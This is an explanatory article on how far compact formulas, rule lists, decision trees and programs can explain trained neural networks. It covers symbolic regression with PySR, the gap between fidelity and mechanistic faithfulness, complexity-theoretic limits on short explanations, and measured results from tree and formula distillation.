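# How far compact formulas, rules and programs explain learned AI models

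## What a compact symbolic model is and what it could explain

A neural network is a computer model that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the numbers inside the network, called weights, by adjusting them until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. Networks in current use have millions to trillions of weights. Anyone with access can read the weights, but reading them does not show why the network turned down a loan application or chose one word over another.

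A compact symbolic model is a formula, rule list, decision tree or program short enough for a person to read and work through. Some researchers fit such a model directly to data and use it instead of a network. Others keep the network and fit a symbolic model to its outputs. This is called distillation, and the simpler model is called a surrogate because it stands in for the network. A good surrogate might help a reader predict what the network will do on a new input, find a mistake in the network, or learn something about the world that the network learned from its data.

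### Formulas, rule lists, trees and programs

A formula combines variables and constants with mathematical operations. Newton's F = ma gives the force on a body as its mass times its acceleration. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026), a paper on fitting formulas to parts of networks, points out that this law is deliberately inexact, because terms for drag or relativity would make it harder to read and, in ordinary settings, hardly more accurate. Physicists were accepting some error in exchange for brevity long before researchers did the same with formulas for neural networks.

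A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the reader tries in order, stopping at the first one that applies. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives one with three rules for predicting whether a person will be arrested within two years. The rules predict an arrest for, in order, men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and people with more than three prior offences. For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. An algorithm named CORELS found the list in data from Florida.

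A decision tree is a set of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict, and every case ends at exactly one verdict. In a lender's tree, the first question might be whether the applicant earns less than 20,000 a year. If so, the lender refuses the loan. If not, the next question is whether the applicant has unpaid debts, and the lender refuses or grants the loan accordingly. As Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, each path from the first question to a verdict is an if-then rule.

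A program can also repeat steps and keep intermediate results. This one counts the 1s in a string of 1s and 0s:

```
total = 0
for character in text:
    if character == "1":
        total = total + 1
return total
```

It works on a string of any length, whereas a plain sum such as x1 + x2 + x3 covers only strings of three characters.

How short is short enough? Researchers usually answer with a count, which they call complexity: the rules in a list, the verdicts in a tree, the lines in a program, the symbols in a formula. The count can then enter the fitting itself. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

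error + λ × size

where error is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong and λ is the price of one more rule. With λ at 0.01, a further rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

Such counts only roughly measure how hard a model is to understand. Guidotti and colleagues note that the total number of conditions in a rule list may be misleading, since many cases stop at an early rule, while understanding a late rule requires keeping all the earlier ones in mind. Difficulty also depends on the reader's background. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) gives the example of an expression containing a dilogarithm (a special function), which may look ordinary to a particle physicist and very odd to a specialist in fluids.

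### What the surrogate is a surrogate of

The most ambitious target is the network's behaviour over all inputs. A model of this behaviour is called a global surrogate, and it has to give roughly the same answer as the network on any input.

A local surrogate approximates a network only near one input. LIME, a widely used method, makes many small changes to an input, records how the network's output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. A variant named SLIME fits a formula instead, and uses nearby real data points as well as the artificial ones. Either fit can be wrong far from its starting input. For example, the line 6x − 9 approximates x² well near x = 3. At x = 3.1 the line gives 9.6 and the square is 9.61, but at x = −3 the line gives −27 and the square is 9. A local surrogate may be enough for a bank customer who wants to know why one application failed, but an auditor cannot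 rely on it to learn how the bank's model treats everybody.

The target can also be one internal part of the network. Tan and colleagues record a chosen part's numerical inputs and outputs, fit a formula to them, and can then run the network with the formula in place of that part. A formula for one part may be short even where no short formula exists for the whole network, but it doesn't explain what the rest of the network does with that part's output.

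### Right answers, matching answers and matching steps

Accuracy measures how often a model's outputs are correct, while fidelity measures how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the model it copies. Guidotti and colleagues calculate both the same way, but for fidelity they use the copied model's predictions in place of the true answers. Suppose a network gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80 of 100 cases, and a surrogate agrees with it in 95. The surrogate's accuracy then lies between 75 and 85 per cent, because each of the five disagreements changes a right answer to a wrong one or a wrong answer to a right one. A surrogate that faithfully copies an inaccurate model will also be inaccurate, as it should be if its purpose is to explain that model.

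Equal accuracy is not evidence of fidelity. Rudin reports that the three-rule list above is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 inputs that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. But CORELS fitted the list to arrest records, not to COMPAS scores, so the two may disagree about many individual people, and the list does not show how COMPAS arrives at a score. Rudin uses the list to argue for replacing COMPAS.

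An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it describes the steps that the network itself carries out. Even an explanation with perfect fidelity can fail this test. For example, on a clock face, nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. A one-line program can do this kind of sum, called modular addition, by adding the numbers and subtracting twelve if the result is above twelve. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer that learned modular addition through a Fourier transform, which rewrites numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect. If such a network never makes a mistake, the one-line program matches its output on every input but describes different steps from the ones the network carries out.

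A rule that copies a model's predictions can misstate how the model makes them, which matters when the predictions are about people. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history and does not use race. Since both inputs correlate with race in the data, a surrogate could copy the predictions fairly well with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". A judge who took that rule as the model's reason would be misinformed. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She argues that COMPAS may well not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. The predictions can still be harsher on one group than on another, but people can check this from outcomes without knowing how the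 model works inside.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a case small enough to check completely. The original model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It uses two units for each number, one that passes positive values and one that passes negative values with the sign flipped. Olah trained a transcoder to copy it. A transcoder is a small network that predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, under a penalty that keeps most of its units inactive. On varied data, the transcoder found the same two units per number. Olah then made one particular input, with a 1 in each of the first three places and 0 elsewhere, five per cent of the training data. This time the transcoder also learned a unit that the original model doesn't have, which responded to this input as a whole and produced the full answer, because one active unit incurs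 a smaller penalty than three.

Olah calls the note very preliminary, and a toy model cannot show how often this happens in large models, but it does show that pressure towards a simple description can itself produce a wrong one. More elaborate tools can have the same problem. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model made of logical operations, whose copy replaces a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps and still matches the behaviour. Two mechanisms that agree on familiar inputs may also give different outputs on unfamiliar ones, where an explanation would be most useful.

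### Inside a transformer

To test whether an explanation has the steps right, researchers change the network's internals, because comparing outputs cannot settle the question. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour through its internal computation. Sharkey and colleagues describe the usual procedure as a loop in which researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, test the proposal, and start again if it fails.

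The network is often a transformer, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through every layer of the network. Each layer adds to it and leaves the earlier contents in place, so the vector serves as a memory that the layers share. Researchers call it the residual stream.

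Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers do the adding. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". One type of head matches the second "Aunt" with the first, fetches the word that followed it, and adds "Sally" to the running vector as a candidate for the next word. MLP layers work on each token's vector separately. They multiply it by a table of weights, apply a simple non-linear function, and multiply again. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities. Perplexity measures how badly those probabilities predict real text, so lower is better.

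A neuron is a single unit in an MLP layer, and its activity is one number. Trying to work out what each neuron stands for mostly fails, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The standard explanation, called superposition, is that the network stores more features than it has neurons, as overlapping patterns of activity. A feature here is a pattern that stands for one property of the input or of the coming output, such as "this text is about basketball". Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads, and evidence that some features span several layers. So anyone who wants a formula or a rule for one part of a language model first has to decide what the parts are. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to find better parts than neurons. They are small networks that rewrite the activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

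A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that produces one behaviour, for instance the attention heads that complete "Aunt" with "Sally". Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means removing a part's activity or overwriting it, perhaps with zeros, and seeing what changes. If those heads do produce "Sally", disabling them should make that word much less likely, and disabling unrelated heads should not.

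### How a search program finds a formula

Symbolic regression finds formulas by searching over mathematical expressions for one that is short and fits the data well. SymTorch runs this search with PySR, an open-source program by the physicist Miles Cranmer, whose method resembles animal breeding. PySR stores each expression as a tree of operations, variables and constants, and by default it measures complexity by counting the nodes in the tree. The expression 3.2 + x has three nodes: the plus sign, the constant and the variable. Cranmer describes the search as follows.

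1. PySR creates several separate populations of small random expressions. The 2023 paper used 40 populations of 1,000; the current defaults in PySR's *API Reference* are 31 populations of 27.
2. It draws a random handful of expressions from a population and holds a tournament. The expression with the best fitness usually wins, though a weaker one occasionally gets through.
3. It copies the winner and mutates the copy: it alters a constant, swaps a plus sign for a multiplication sign, adds a node, or cuts off a branch. Now and then it performs a crossover instead, in which two winners exchange branches. The offspring replace the oldest members of the population, whatever their quality, which keeps one early success from taking over.
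4. After many such rounds PySR simplifies the expressions by algebra and tunes their constants with a standard numerical optimiser.
5. It records the most accurate expression so far at each complexity, copies some expressions from one population to another, and returns to the tournaments.

Simplification waits until step 4 because simplifying earlier could remove useful intermediate expressions. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but one mutation could turn it into x·x − x·y. Tuning the constants matters even more in practice. Random mutation might produce the right form of a law, but the expression could still lose the tournament because its constant is 1.9 when the best fit is 2.54. Fitness combines the loss (by default the mean squared error on the data) with a penalty on complexity levels that already have many expressions, so that the search keeps working on short and long expressions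 at once.

The result is a menu. *ASP-Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025), an application to fluid mechanics, defines the Pareto front as the set of expressions for which no rival has both lower complexity and lower error. Moving along the front, a reader pays for each gain in accuracy with a longer formula. To pick one, PySR gives each expression a score relative to the next simpler one on the front:

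score = −ln(new loss / old loss) / (new complexity − old complexity)

Suppose the loss falls from 0.10 to 0.01 as complexity goes from 5 to 7. The ratio is 0.1, its negative natural logarithm is 2.30, and dividing by the two added nodes gives 1.15. The next expression on the front has complexity 15 and a loss of 0.009. Here the ratio is 0.9, its negative logarithm is 0.105, and dividing by the eight added nodes gives 0.013. Those eight nodes barely reduce the loss, so PySR chooses the expression of complexity 7.

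The default rule also requires the chosen expression's loss to be at most 1.5 times the lowest on the front. In the example, the limit is 0.0135, so the expression with a loss of 0.01 qualifies. If the long expression had reached a loss of 0.005, the limit would have dropped to 0.0075 and PySR would have chosen the long expression despite its low score.

A demonstration in PySR's *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data* shows why the condition is needed. It uses 100 data points with five variables, generated without noise from the law 2.5382 cos(x3) + x0² − 0.5.

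| Expression found (constants rounded) | Complexity | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.43 | 1 | 42.35 | 0 |
| x0² | 3 | 3.44 | 1.26 |
| x0² − 0.28 | 5 | 3.36 | 0.01 |
| x0² + cos(x3) | 6 | 1.37 | 0.90 |
| x0² + 2.46 cos(x3) | 8 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| x0² + 2.54 (cos(x3) − 0.20) | 10 | 0.00 | infinite |

The last line is the true law with its terms rearranged. If the search had ended one line earlier, selecting by score alone would have given x0², which lacks the cosine, while the default rule would have given the expression of complexity 8. Real data contain noise, so no expression gets an infinite score and the choice depends more on the rule.

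PySR's front holds the best expressions its search found, but a shorter or better formula may exist. CORELS can prove that no rule list scores better on its objective, and Rudin says it did so for the Florida data in under a minute. However, it searches a far smaller space, with no real-valued constants to tune.

To explain a network, researchers give PySR the network's own inputs and outputs instead of measurements. Tan and colleagues warn that the space of possible expressions grows combinatorially with the number of variables. This makes the search difficult in a language model, where the running vector has hundreds or thousands of entries. They also stress inductive bias, a restriction built into a network's design or training that favours some solutions over others. Without a suitable one, a network may spread a single function over several components, and a formula fitted to any one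 of them then describes only part of that function.

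## What mathematics says about short explanations of large models

When PySR fails to find a good short formula, either its search missed one or none exists. The output looks the same in both cases, and more computing time can help only in the first. Proofs can partly resolve this ambiguity without any search, by establishing limits on how short an exact description can be and how quickly anyone can be sure of finding it.

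### The shortest exact description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The program must return the right output for every possible input, but there is no limit on its running time. For example, suppose a function takes a string of a million 1s and 0s and returns 1 if the number of 1s is even, and 0 otherwise. A table of its outputs would have 2^1,000,000 entries, but a loop of a few lines computes it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny.

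The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Switching to another programming language changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can interpret programs written in another. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every function. The length of any program that computes a function is an upper limit on the function's complexity, but proving that no shorter program exists is usually impossible.

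In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) proves that any explanation with a clearly lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model differs from it on at least one input, and that an explanation without errors is at least as complex as the model. The proof is by contradiction. If a model had a complexity of 1,000 bits and a 900-bit program gave the same output on every input, that program would compute the model's function, so the model's complexity would be at most 900 bits.

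Both results therefore follow almost directly from the definition. They apply to every model, however simple, but do not show how many errors a simpler explanation makes. The error rate could be as low as one in a trillion, and researchers have to measure it case by case. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) does this for maps of the pixels that influence an image classifier. Smoothing such a map makes it easier to read but less faithful to the network.

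The proof does not use the number of weights. Rao's estimate for a network, roughly the number of weights times the bits needed to write each one, is only an upper limit. A network with a billion weights all set to zero returns the same output for every input, so one line can describe it. Trained networks can also have much shorter descriptions. In work on small networks, researchers cut a program of 16 million lines to three.

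The training procedure gives another upper limit. If every step of training is repeatable, the training code, the data and the starting random numbers reproduce the network exactly. For a network that learns modular addition, a one-line rule generates all the data, so a script of perhaps a hundred lines specifies the whole function, including any mistakes. But a short program can be a poor explanation, since a reader of this script would learn nothing about the Fourier method inside the network. The limit is also of little use for a large language model, because the training text usually takes up far more space than the weights.

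Rao's results also require an explanation to match the model on every possible input, including those that never occur. Most possible grids of pixels look like static, and an explanation of a photograph classifier could be wrong about static but right about every photograph. The claim fails for the average error over inputs that do occur, although Rao extends it to that case. A model could return "no" on every input that occurs and follow a very complicated pattern on the rest. The one-word explanation "no" would then have an average error of zero.

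This matters for Rao's conclusion that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error all at once. A regulator might ask only that an explanation match a bank's model on the kind of applications people actually send in. The complexity gap gives no reason to think this impossible.

### Counting the functions that have short programs

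Short programs are scarce, and one can show this by counting. Five yes-or-no inputs can take 2^5 = 32 combinations of values. A yes-or-no function assigns an output to each combination, so there are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, such functions. The number of programs of at most 20 bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^20 = 2^21 − 1

or about 2.1 million. Each program computes at most one function, so fewer than 0.05 per cent of the functions have a program that short. For all the others, even the best program is not much shorter than the plain table of 32 outputs.

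However many inputs are used, fewer than one function in a thousand has a program at least 11 bits shorter than its table of outputs. With ten yes-or-no inputs, for example, the table has 1,024 bits, so the program would have to be 1,013 bits or less.

An explanation that is allowed some mistakes can be shorter, but for most functions it is still long. Rao considers a function of n input bits, with a coin toss setting the output for each of the 2^n possible inputs. Almost certainly, every explanation below a certain length is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao gives this length as almost 2^n bits, but the proof works only up to about 0.18 × 2^n. For 20 input bits, that is about 189,000 bits, compared with just over a million for the complete table of outputs.

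But trained networks are not drawn at random from all functions. Their data have regularities, and the functions people most want computed, such as addition or sorting, are among the tiny minority with short programs. The counting argument can't show whether a particular network's function has a short program.

Smoothness alone does not guarantee a short description. A smooth model's output changes little when its input changes little, so Rao approximates the model by dividing the input space into cells and recording one value per cell. With ten intervals per input variable, two variables need 100 cells and twenty need 10^20. Only some smooth functions need such long descriptions, although Rao treats this growth as intrinsic to smooth functions. The average of twenty variables, for example, is smooth and can be written in one line. Near a single input, one recorded value may be enough, which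 is why a local surrogate can be much shorter than a global one.

Arbitrary facts, like the results of coin tosses, are much harder to compress than addition. Suppose a language model has memorised the birthdays of a million people. A person's name doesn't determine their birthday, and specifying one day out of 365 takes log2 365, or about 8.5 bits. Almost no list of a million birthdays has a description much shorter than 8.5 million bits, about a megabyte. If a model with a billion weights held one bit of such information per weight, an exact description would take about 125 megabytes, or some 60,000 printed pages.

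The procedure for looking up a fact may still be short. "Find the name and return the date beside it" is one line, however long the list is. So memorised facts rule out a compact model of everything a language model outputs, but not a compact account of how it retrieves a fact.

### Writing a network out as a decision tree

Many networks have an exact symbolic form. The conversion is simplest with ReLU (rectified linear unit) neurons, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For a given input, each neuron is either on or off. When the set of neurons that are on is fixed, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output is a weighted sum of its inputs.

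In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) converts a neural network into a decision tree that gives the same output on every input. Each question in the tree is whether a particular neuron is on, and each path ends in the weighted sum that holds for the inputs that reach it. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) contains a formal proof of this equivalence for all ReLU networks whose signals only move forward.

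One of Aytekin's examples is small enough to read. He trained a network to compute x² from 5,000 points between −2.5 and 2.5. It has two layers of two neurons each, followed by an output neuron. (The neurons are leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative numbers instead of removing them, but the method is the same.) Four neurons give 2^4 = 16 paths. Many of these are impossible, since a number below −1.16 cannot also be above 0.32. Without them, five remain:

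| Range of x | What the network computes |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

The table shows errors that the formula x² leaves out. At zero the network returns −0.12, although no square is negative. The ranges are not symmetric about zero, so the network has not learned the symmetry of the curve. Above 1 its output is a straight line, and at x = 5 it returns about 14.5 instead of 25.

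In larger networks, every additional neuron can double the number of paths, and Aytekin notes that 64 neurons in the first layer give at least 2^64 branches, about 18 billion billion. Removing impossible paths worked well for x² because the network had one input. In that case, 64 first-layer neurons can switch at no more than 64 points, which divide the number line into at most 65 ranges. With 64 or more inputs, all 2^64 combinations of neuron states can occur. Aytekin also suggests dropping the branches that no training example reaches, but the tree then gives no output for new inputs that would follow those branches.

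Each question is also hard to read, because it compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold, and for a photograph that means every pixel. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) present a faster conversion program but concede that its trees are "possibly too complex to understand". They use the trees to calculate how much each input contributes to an output, but expect the trees' size to cause trouble on image tasks.

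The exact result does not extend to networks whose neurons have smoothly curved responses, because each such neuron needs infinitely many branches. Aytekin proposes replacing the curve with a few straight pieces, which makes the tree an approximation. His proofs cover several kinds of layer but not the attention heads of a transformer.

Sometimes a network is a shorter description than the equivalent decision tree. Lee and Jaakkola (2019) show in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* that M neurons are enough to encode a tree with 2^M leaves, so 30 neurons can encode a tree with over a billion. A symbolic description can also be long because its form doesn't suit the problem. To decide whether a string of n bits has an even number of 1s, a tree that checks one bit per question needs 2^n leaves, while a program needs only a few lines. An enormous exact tree therefore does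 not prove that a network has no short exact description in another form.

### How hard it is to find an explanation

A short explanation may exist and still take too long to find. Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For NP-complete problems, checking a proposed solution is quick, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds one. Most researchers believe none exists.

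Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, apply this theory to questions about single decisions. Take a loan form made up of yes-or-no answers. An applicant might ask for the fewest answers that would have to change to reverse the verdict. Another request is for the smallest set of answers that settles the verdict whatever the rest may be. A half-completed form raises a counting question: how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? The difficulty depends on the type of model:

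| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the verdict | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of answers that settles it | NP-complete | polynomial time | harder than NP-complete |
| Number of completions that win approval | polynomial time | intractable | intractable |

The entries "harder" and "intractable" rest on standard but unproved assumptions of the same kind as the belief about NP-complete problems.

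Networks are hard to explain because they can carry out logical operations. For inputs of 0 and 1, a ReLU neuron that computes 1 − x acts as NOT, and one that computes x + y − 1 acts as AND. An engineer could combine such neurons into a network that outputs "yes" only when its input solves a hard logic puzzle. Finding out whether any changes to an input that gets "no" would produce "yes" then means finding out whether the puzzle has a solution. With 100 inputs, there are about 10^30 candidate solutions.

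The table mostly supports the common view that trees and linear models are easier to explain than networks, but trees and linear models each have a hard question of their own. Barceló and colleagues also prove that the count can be approximated efficiently for a linear model but, under the usual assumptions, not for a network. Under a further unproved assumption, and with a limit on the number of digits in each weight, the question about the fewest changes is harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6.

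All of these are worst-case results, which Barceló and colleagues list as a limitation. They imply that no fast method succeeds on every network. Training on loan records is unlikely to produce a network that encodes a logic puzzle, so a method that fails on such networks may still do well on the ones banks use. The questions about the fewest changes and the smallest set also require the smallest possible answer, which people may not need. An applicant who learns that three changes would secure the loan has a useful explanation even if two would be enough.

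The search for circuits runs into similar obstacles. It relies on the idea that networks might carry out their abilities through small circuits, which Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) call the circuit hypothesis in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. Even checking a circuit can be hard. For example, a circuit that always answers "no" matches the puzzle network on every input only if the puzzle has no solution, so checking the circuit means proving that no solution exists. In practice, researchers test a circuit on a sample of inputs, which doesn't guarantee that it matches the network on the rest.

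Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) prove in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* that understanding circuits remains computationally hard even when many practical obstacles are assumed away. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee an answer close to the right one. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method whose running time grows with the number of pairs of network locations it examines, so doubling the locations roughly quadruples the running time. If the standard assumptions hold, no method this fast can solve the NP-hard versions of the task on every network. CircuitLasso may still find good circuits in the models that people train, but only testing those circuits can show whether it does.

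### Several explanations for one network

A search can also find more than one valid circuit. Suppose two neurons, u and v, each switch on when the same two inputs are both 1, and the output neuron switches on if at least one of them is on. Deleting either u or v alone doesn't change the output. One researcher could therefore report a circuit through u and another a circuit through v. Both circuits would reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly, and neither would contain an unnecessary part.

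Two people can disagree about what even a single neuron computes. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. If 1 stands for true, the neuron computes AND. If 1 stands for false, its output is false only when both inputs are false, so it computes OR. The data determine what the numbers mean at the network's inputs and outputs, but the researcher has to choose what they mean deeper inside.

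A stricter test compares the network with a proposed algorithm step by step. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the activity that supposedly holds an intermediate result from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Several algorithms can pass this test. For example, a network could copy three numbers in its middle layer and add them in its output neuron. One proposed algorithm adds the first two numbers and then the third. If the network is run on 1, 2, 3 and on 5, 7, 8, this algorithm predicts that replacing 1 + 2 with 5 + 7 in the first run will give 12 + 3 = 15, and it does. Another algorithm adds the last two numbers and then the first. It predicts that replacing 2 + 3 with 7 + 8 will give 1 + 15 = 16, which is also correct. Both algorithms correctly predict the result of every such swap, although the network adds all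 three numbers in a single step.

The ambiguity extends beyond addition. Other small networks also match several algorithms perfectly, and one algorithm can match several different parts of a network's activity equally well. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that different ways of analysing a language model can yield distinct circuits for the same behaviour, and calls this the Rashomon effect. Similarly, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can find different features.

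Such examples prove that more than one explanation can get a perfect score on the same test. They don't show how many explanations of a large trained network would pass several kinds of test combined. How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for. Either circuit is enough to predict the answers of the network with the duplicate neurons. But an engineer who knows only about the circuit through u can't remove the behaviour by deleting u, because the duplicate neuron still produces it.

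## Copying a whole model's behaviour into rules, trees or formulas

A short description of a large model is likely to be wrong on some inputs, and only measurement can show how often it is wrong on the inputs that matter. Researchers can measure this by distilling the whole model into rules, a tree or a formula and comparing its outputs with the original model's. This doesn't require the model's weights, so it also works on commercial models available only through an interface.

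### Growing a tree by querying a network

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, an early method for turning a network into a decision tree. Ordinary tree-growing algorithms learn from a fixed set of examples. Each question in the tree divides that set, so the questions near the bottom are based on very few examples. TREPAN can always get more, because the network can label any new example.

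TREPAN first replaces the true answers in the training data with the network's answers. To choose a question for a point in the tree, it generates extra cases that would reach that point and runs the network on them, until it has at least 1,000 cases there. A question may take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", which replaces several ordinary questions.

TREPAN first extends the unfinished branch that accounts for the most disagreement between the tree and the network. It scores each branch by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree. A branch that receives 40 per cent of cases and disagrees with the network on a fifth of them scores 0.08, so TREPAN extends it before a branch that receives 5 per cent and disagrees on half, which scores 0.025. A branch is finished when it is almost certain that the network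 assigns nearly all its cases to the same class. In the experiments, TREPAN also stopped once a tree had 15 questions.

Craven and Shavlik copied networks with at most 40 hidden neurons on four tasks. For comparison, they used C4.5, a standard algorithm of the time, to grow trees directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in TREPAN tree (average) |
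|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

The fidelity figures look high, but on the promoter task (finding stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene) the tree and the network often make different mistakes. Their accuracy differs by only three points, yet they disagree on 14.3 per cent of cases. Because there are only two possible answers, the tree is right and the network wrong in about 5.7 per cent of all cases, and the reverse is true in about 8.7 per cent. The network is wrong in 9.4 per cent of cases, so the tree fails to reproduce about 60 per cent of the network's mistakes, and someone who studied the tree to find them would miss most of them.

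The figures also apply only to test cases from the same source as the training data. Later methods extended the idea to other kinds of network. For example, VIPER copies networks that choose actions.

### What a longer copy gains

Craven and Shavlik warn that in some domains only a very large tree would match a network closely. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) gives some idea of how much extra length can improve fidelity, though for formulas instead of trees. Liu and Yang trained 32 models of four kinds on data from a trial with 19,435 stroke patients to predict who would die or need care, and deliberately planted a flaw in 24 of them. They copied each model in two ways. An analyst's standard recipe gave a formula of 42 terms. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, queried the models through a calculation tool and wrote formulas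 with a median of 128 terms.

They measured fidelity by R², the share of the variation in a model's outputs that the copy reproduces. A perfect copy scores 1.

| Kind of model copied | R² of the 42-term formula | R² of GPT-6 Astra's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (mostly a weighted sum) | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Explainable boosting machine (a sum of curves, plus some pairs of inputs) | 0.973 | 0.990 |
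| Gradient-boosted trees (many small trees added together) | 0.948 | 0.977 |
| Neural network | 0.925 | 0.941 |
| All 32 models | 0.959 | 0.976 |

Tripling the number of terms removed about two fifths of the remaining mismatch. The extra length may not explain all of this improvement, because the longer formulas also had a median of 25.5 products of two inputs, while the analyst's recipe allowed only two such products. A formula with 128 terms is also hard to read.

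The neural networks were the hardest to copy. If a network predicted a 50 per cent risk for a patient, an average-sized error would put the prediction from GPT-6 Astra's formula at about 43 or 57 per cent. Giving GPT-6 Astra the weights of the two unflawed networks made almost no difference to R², which was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them.

A faithful copy also reproduces whatever the model has wrongly learned. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unflawed models, such as one input changing the effect of another. Only 11 per cent of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of inputs.

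### Copies that hold near one input

LIME fits a weighted sum near one input, and SLIME fits a formula. In both, altered versions of the input count for more the closer they are to the original. SLIME, for instance, uses the weight

exp(−distance² / σ²)

so a version at distance σ counts 37 per cent as much as the original, and one at distance 2σ counts less than 2 per cent. The real data points that SLIME adds have a weight of their own.

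Tan and colleagues compared LIME and SLIME on eight tabular datasets, including census incomes, credit records, house prices and concrete strength. They trained a small network on each dataset, picked five inputs at random, and tested both surrogates on 500 new points around each input. On average SLIME was much closer to the network, but the results varied between inputs. For one person in the income data, LIME matched the network's probabilities almost exactly, while SLIME's estimates were far off.

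The house-price results also cast doubt on the size of SLIME's lead. LIME's R² there ranged from −74 to −7. A negative R² means that a surrogate does worse than a constant equal to the network's average output in the area. A weighted sum with all its weights set to zero can produce that constant, so a linear fit to the right area should hardly ever fall far below zero. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with its default settings, which probably fitted it to a much wider area than the one they tested. Much of the gap may therefore come from the choice of area rather than the change from sums to formulas.

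SLIME's own R² was negative for three of the five houses. One of those three had the most readable formula of the set:

1.43 × income / household size − 0.36 × rooms

It has a plausible story behind it (richer districts with smaller households cost more), and it copies the network worse than a constant does.

Deeper networks are harder to copy, even locally. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) found that the fidelity of linear surrogates fell steeply as the networks gained layers, and that the fidelity of decision trees levelled off or dropped beyond two or three layers. The paper's conclusion that linear models are fundamentally unable to approximate such networks is too strong for smooth networks, because any smooth function is almost linear within a small enough area. Shrinking the area would restore the fidelity, but the explanation would then cover fewer cases.

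### A classifier has many equivalent formulas

When a network outputs a number, such as a price, a surrogate can try to match that number. A network that sorts cases into two classes could compute many different quantities and still give the same classifications, as Wetzel (2024) explains in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Regression Gradients*. Suppose a network has learned to separate the points inside a circle of radius 1 from those outside. It could compute x² + y² and compare the result with 1, compute (x² + y²)³ and compare that with 1, or compute 10(x² + y²) + 7 and compare that with 17. Any increasing function of x² + y² gives the same classifications, provided the cut-off is adjusted to match.

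A formula fitted directly to the network's output would therefore include whichever function training happened to produce, which could be long and unrelated to circles. Wetzel groups all these functions into one equivalence class and searches it for a function that people can read.

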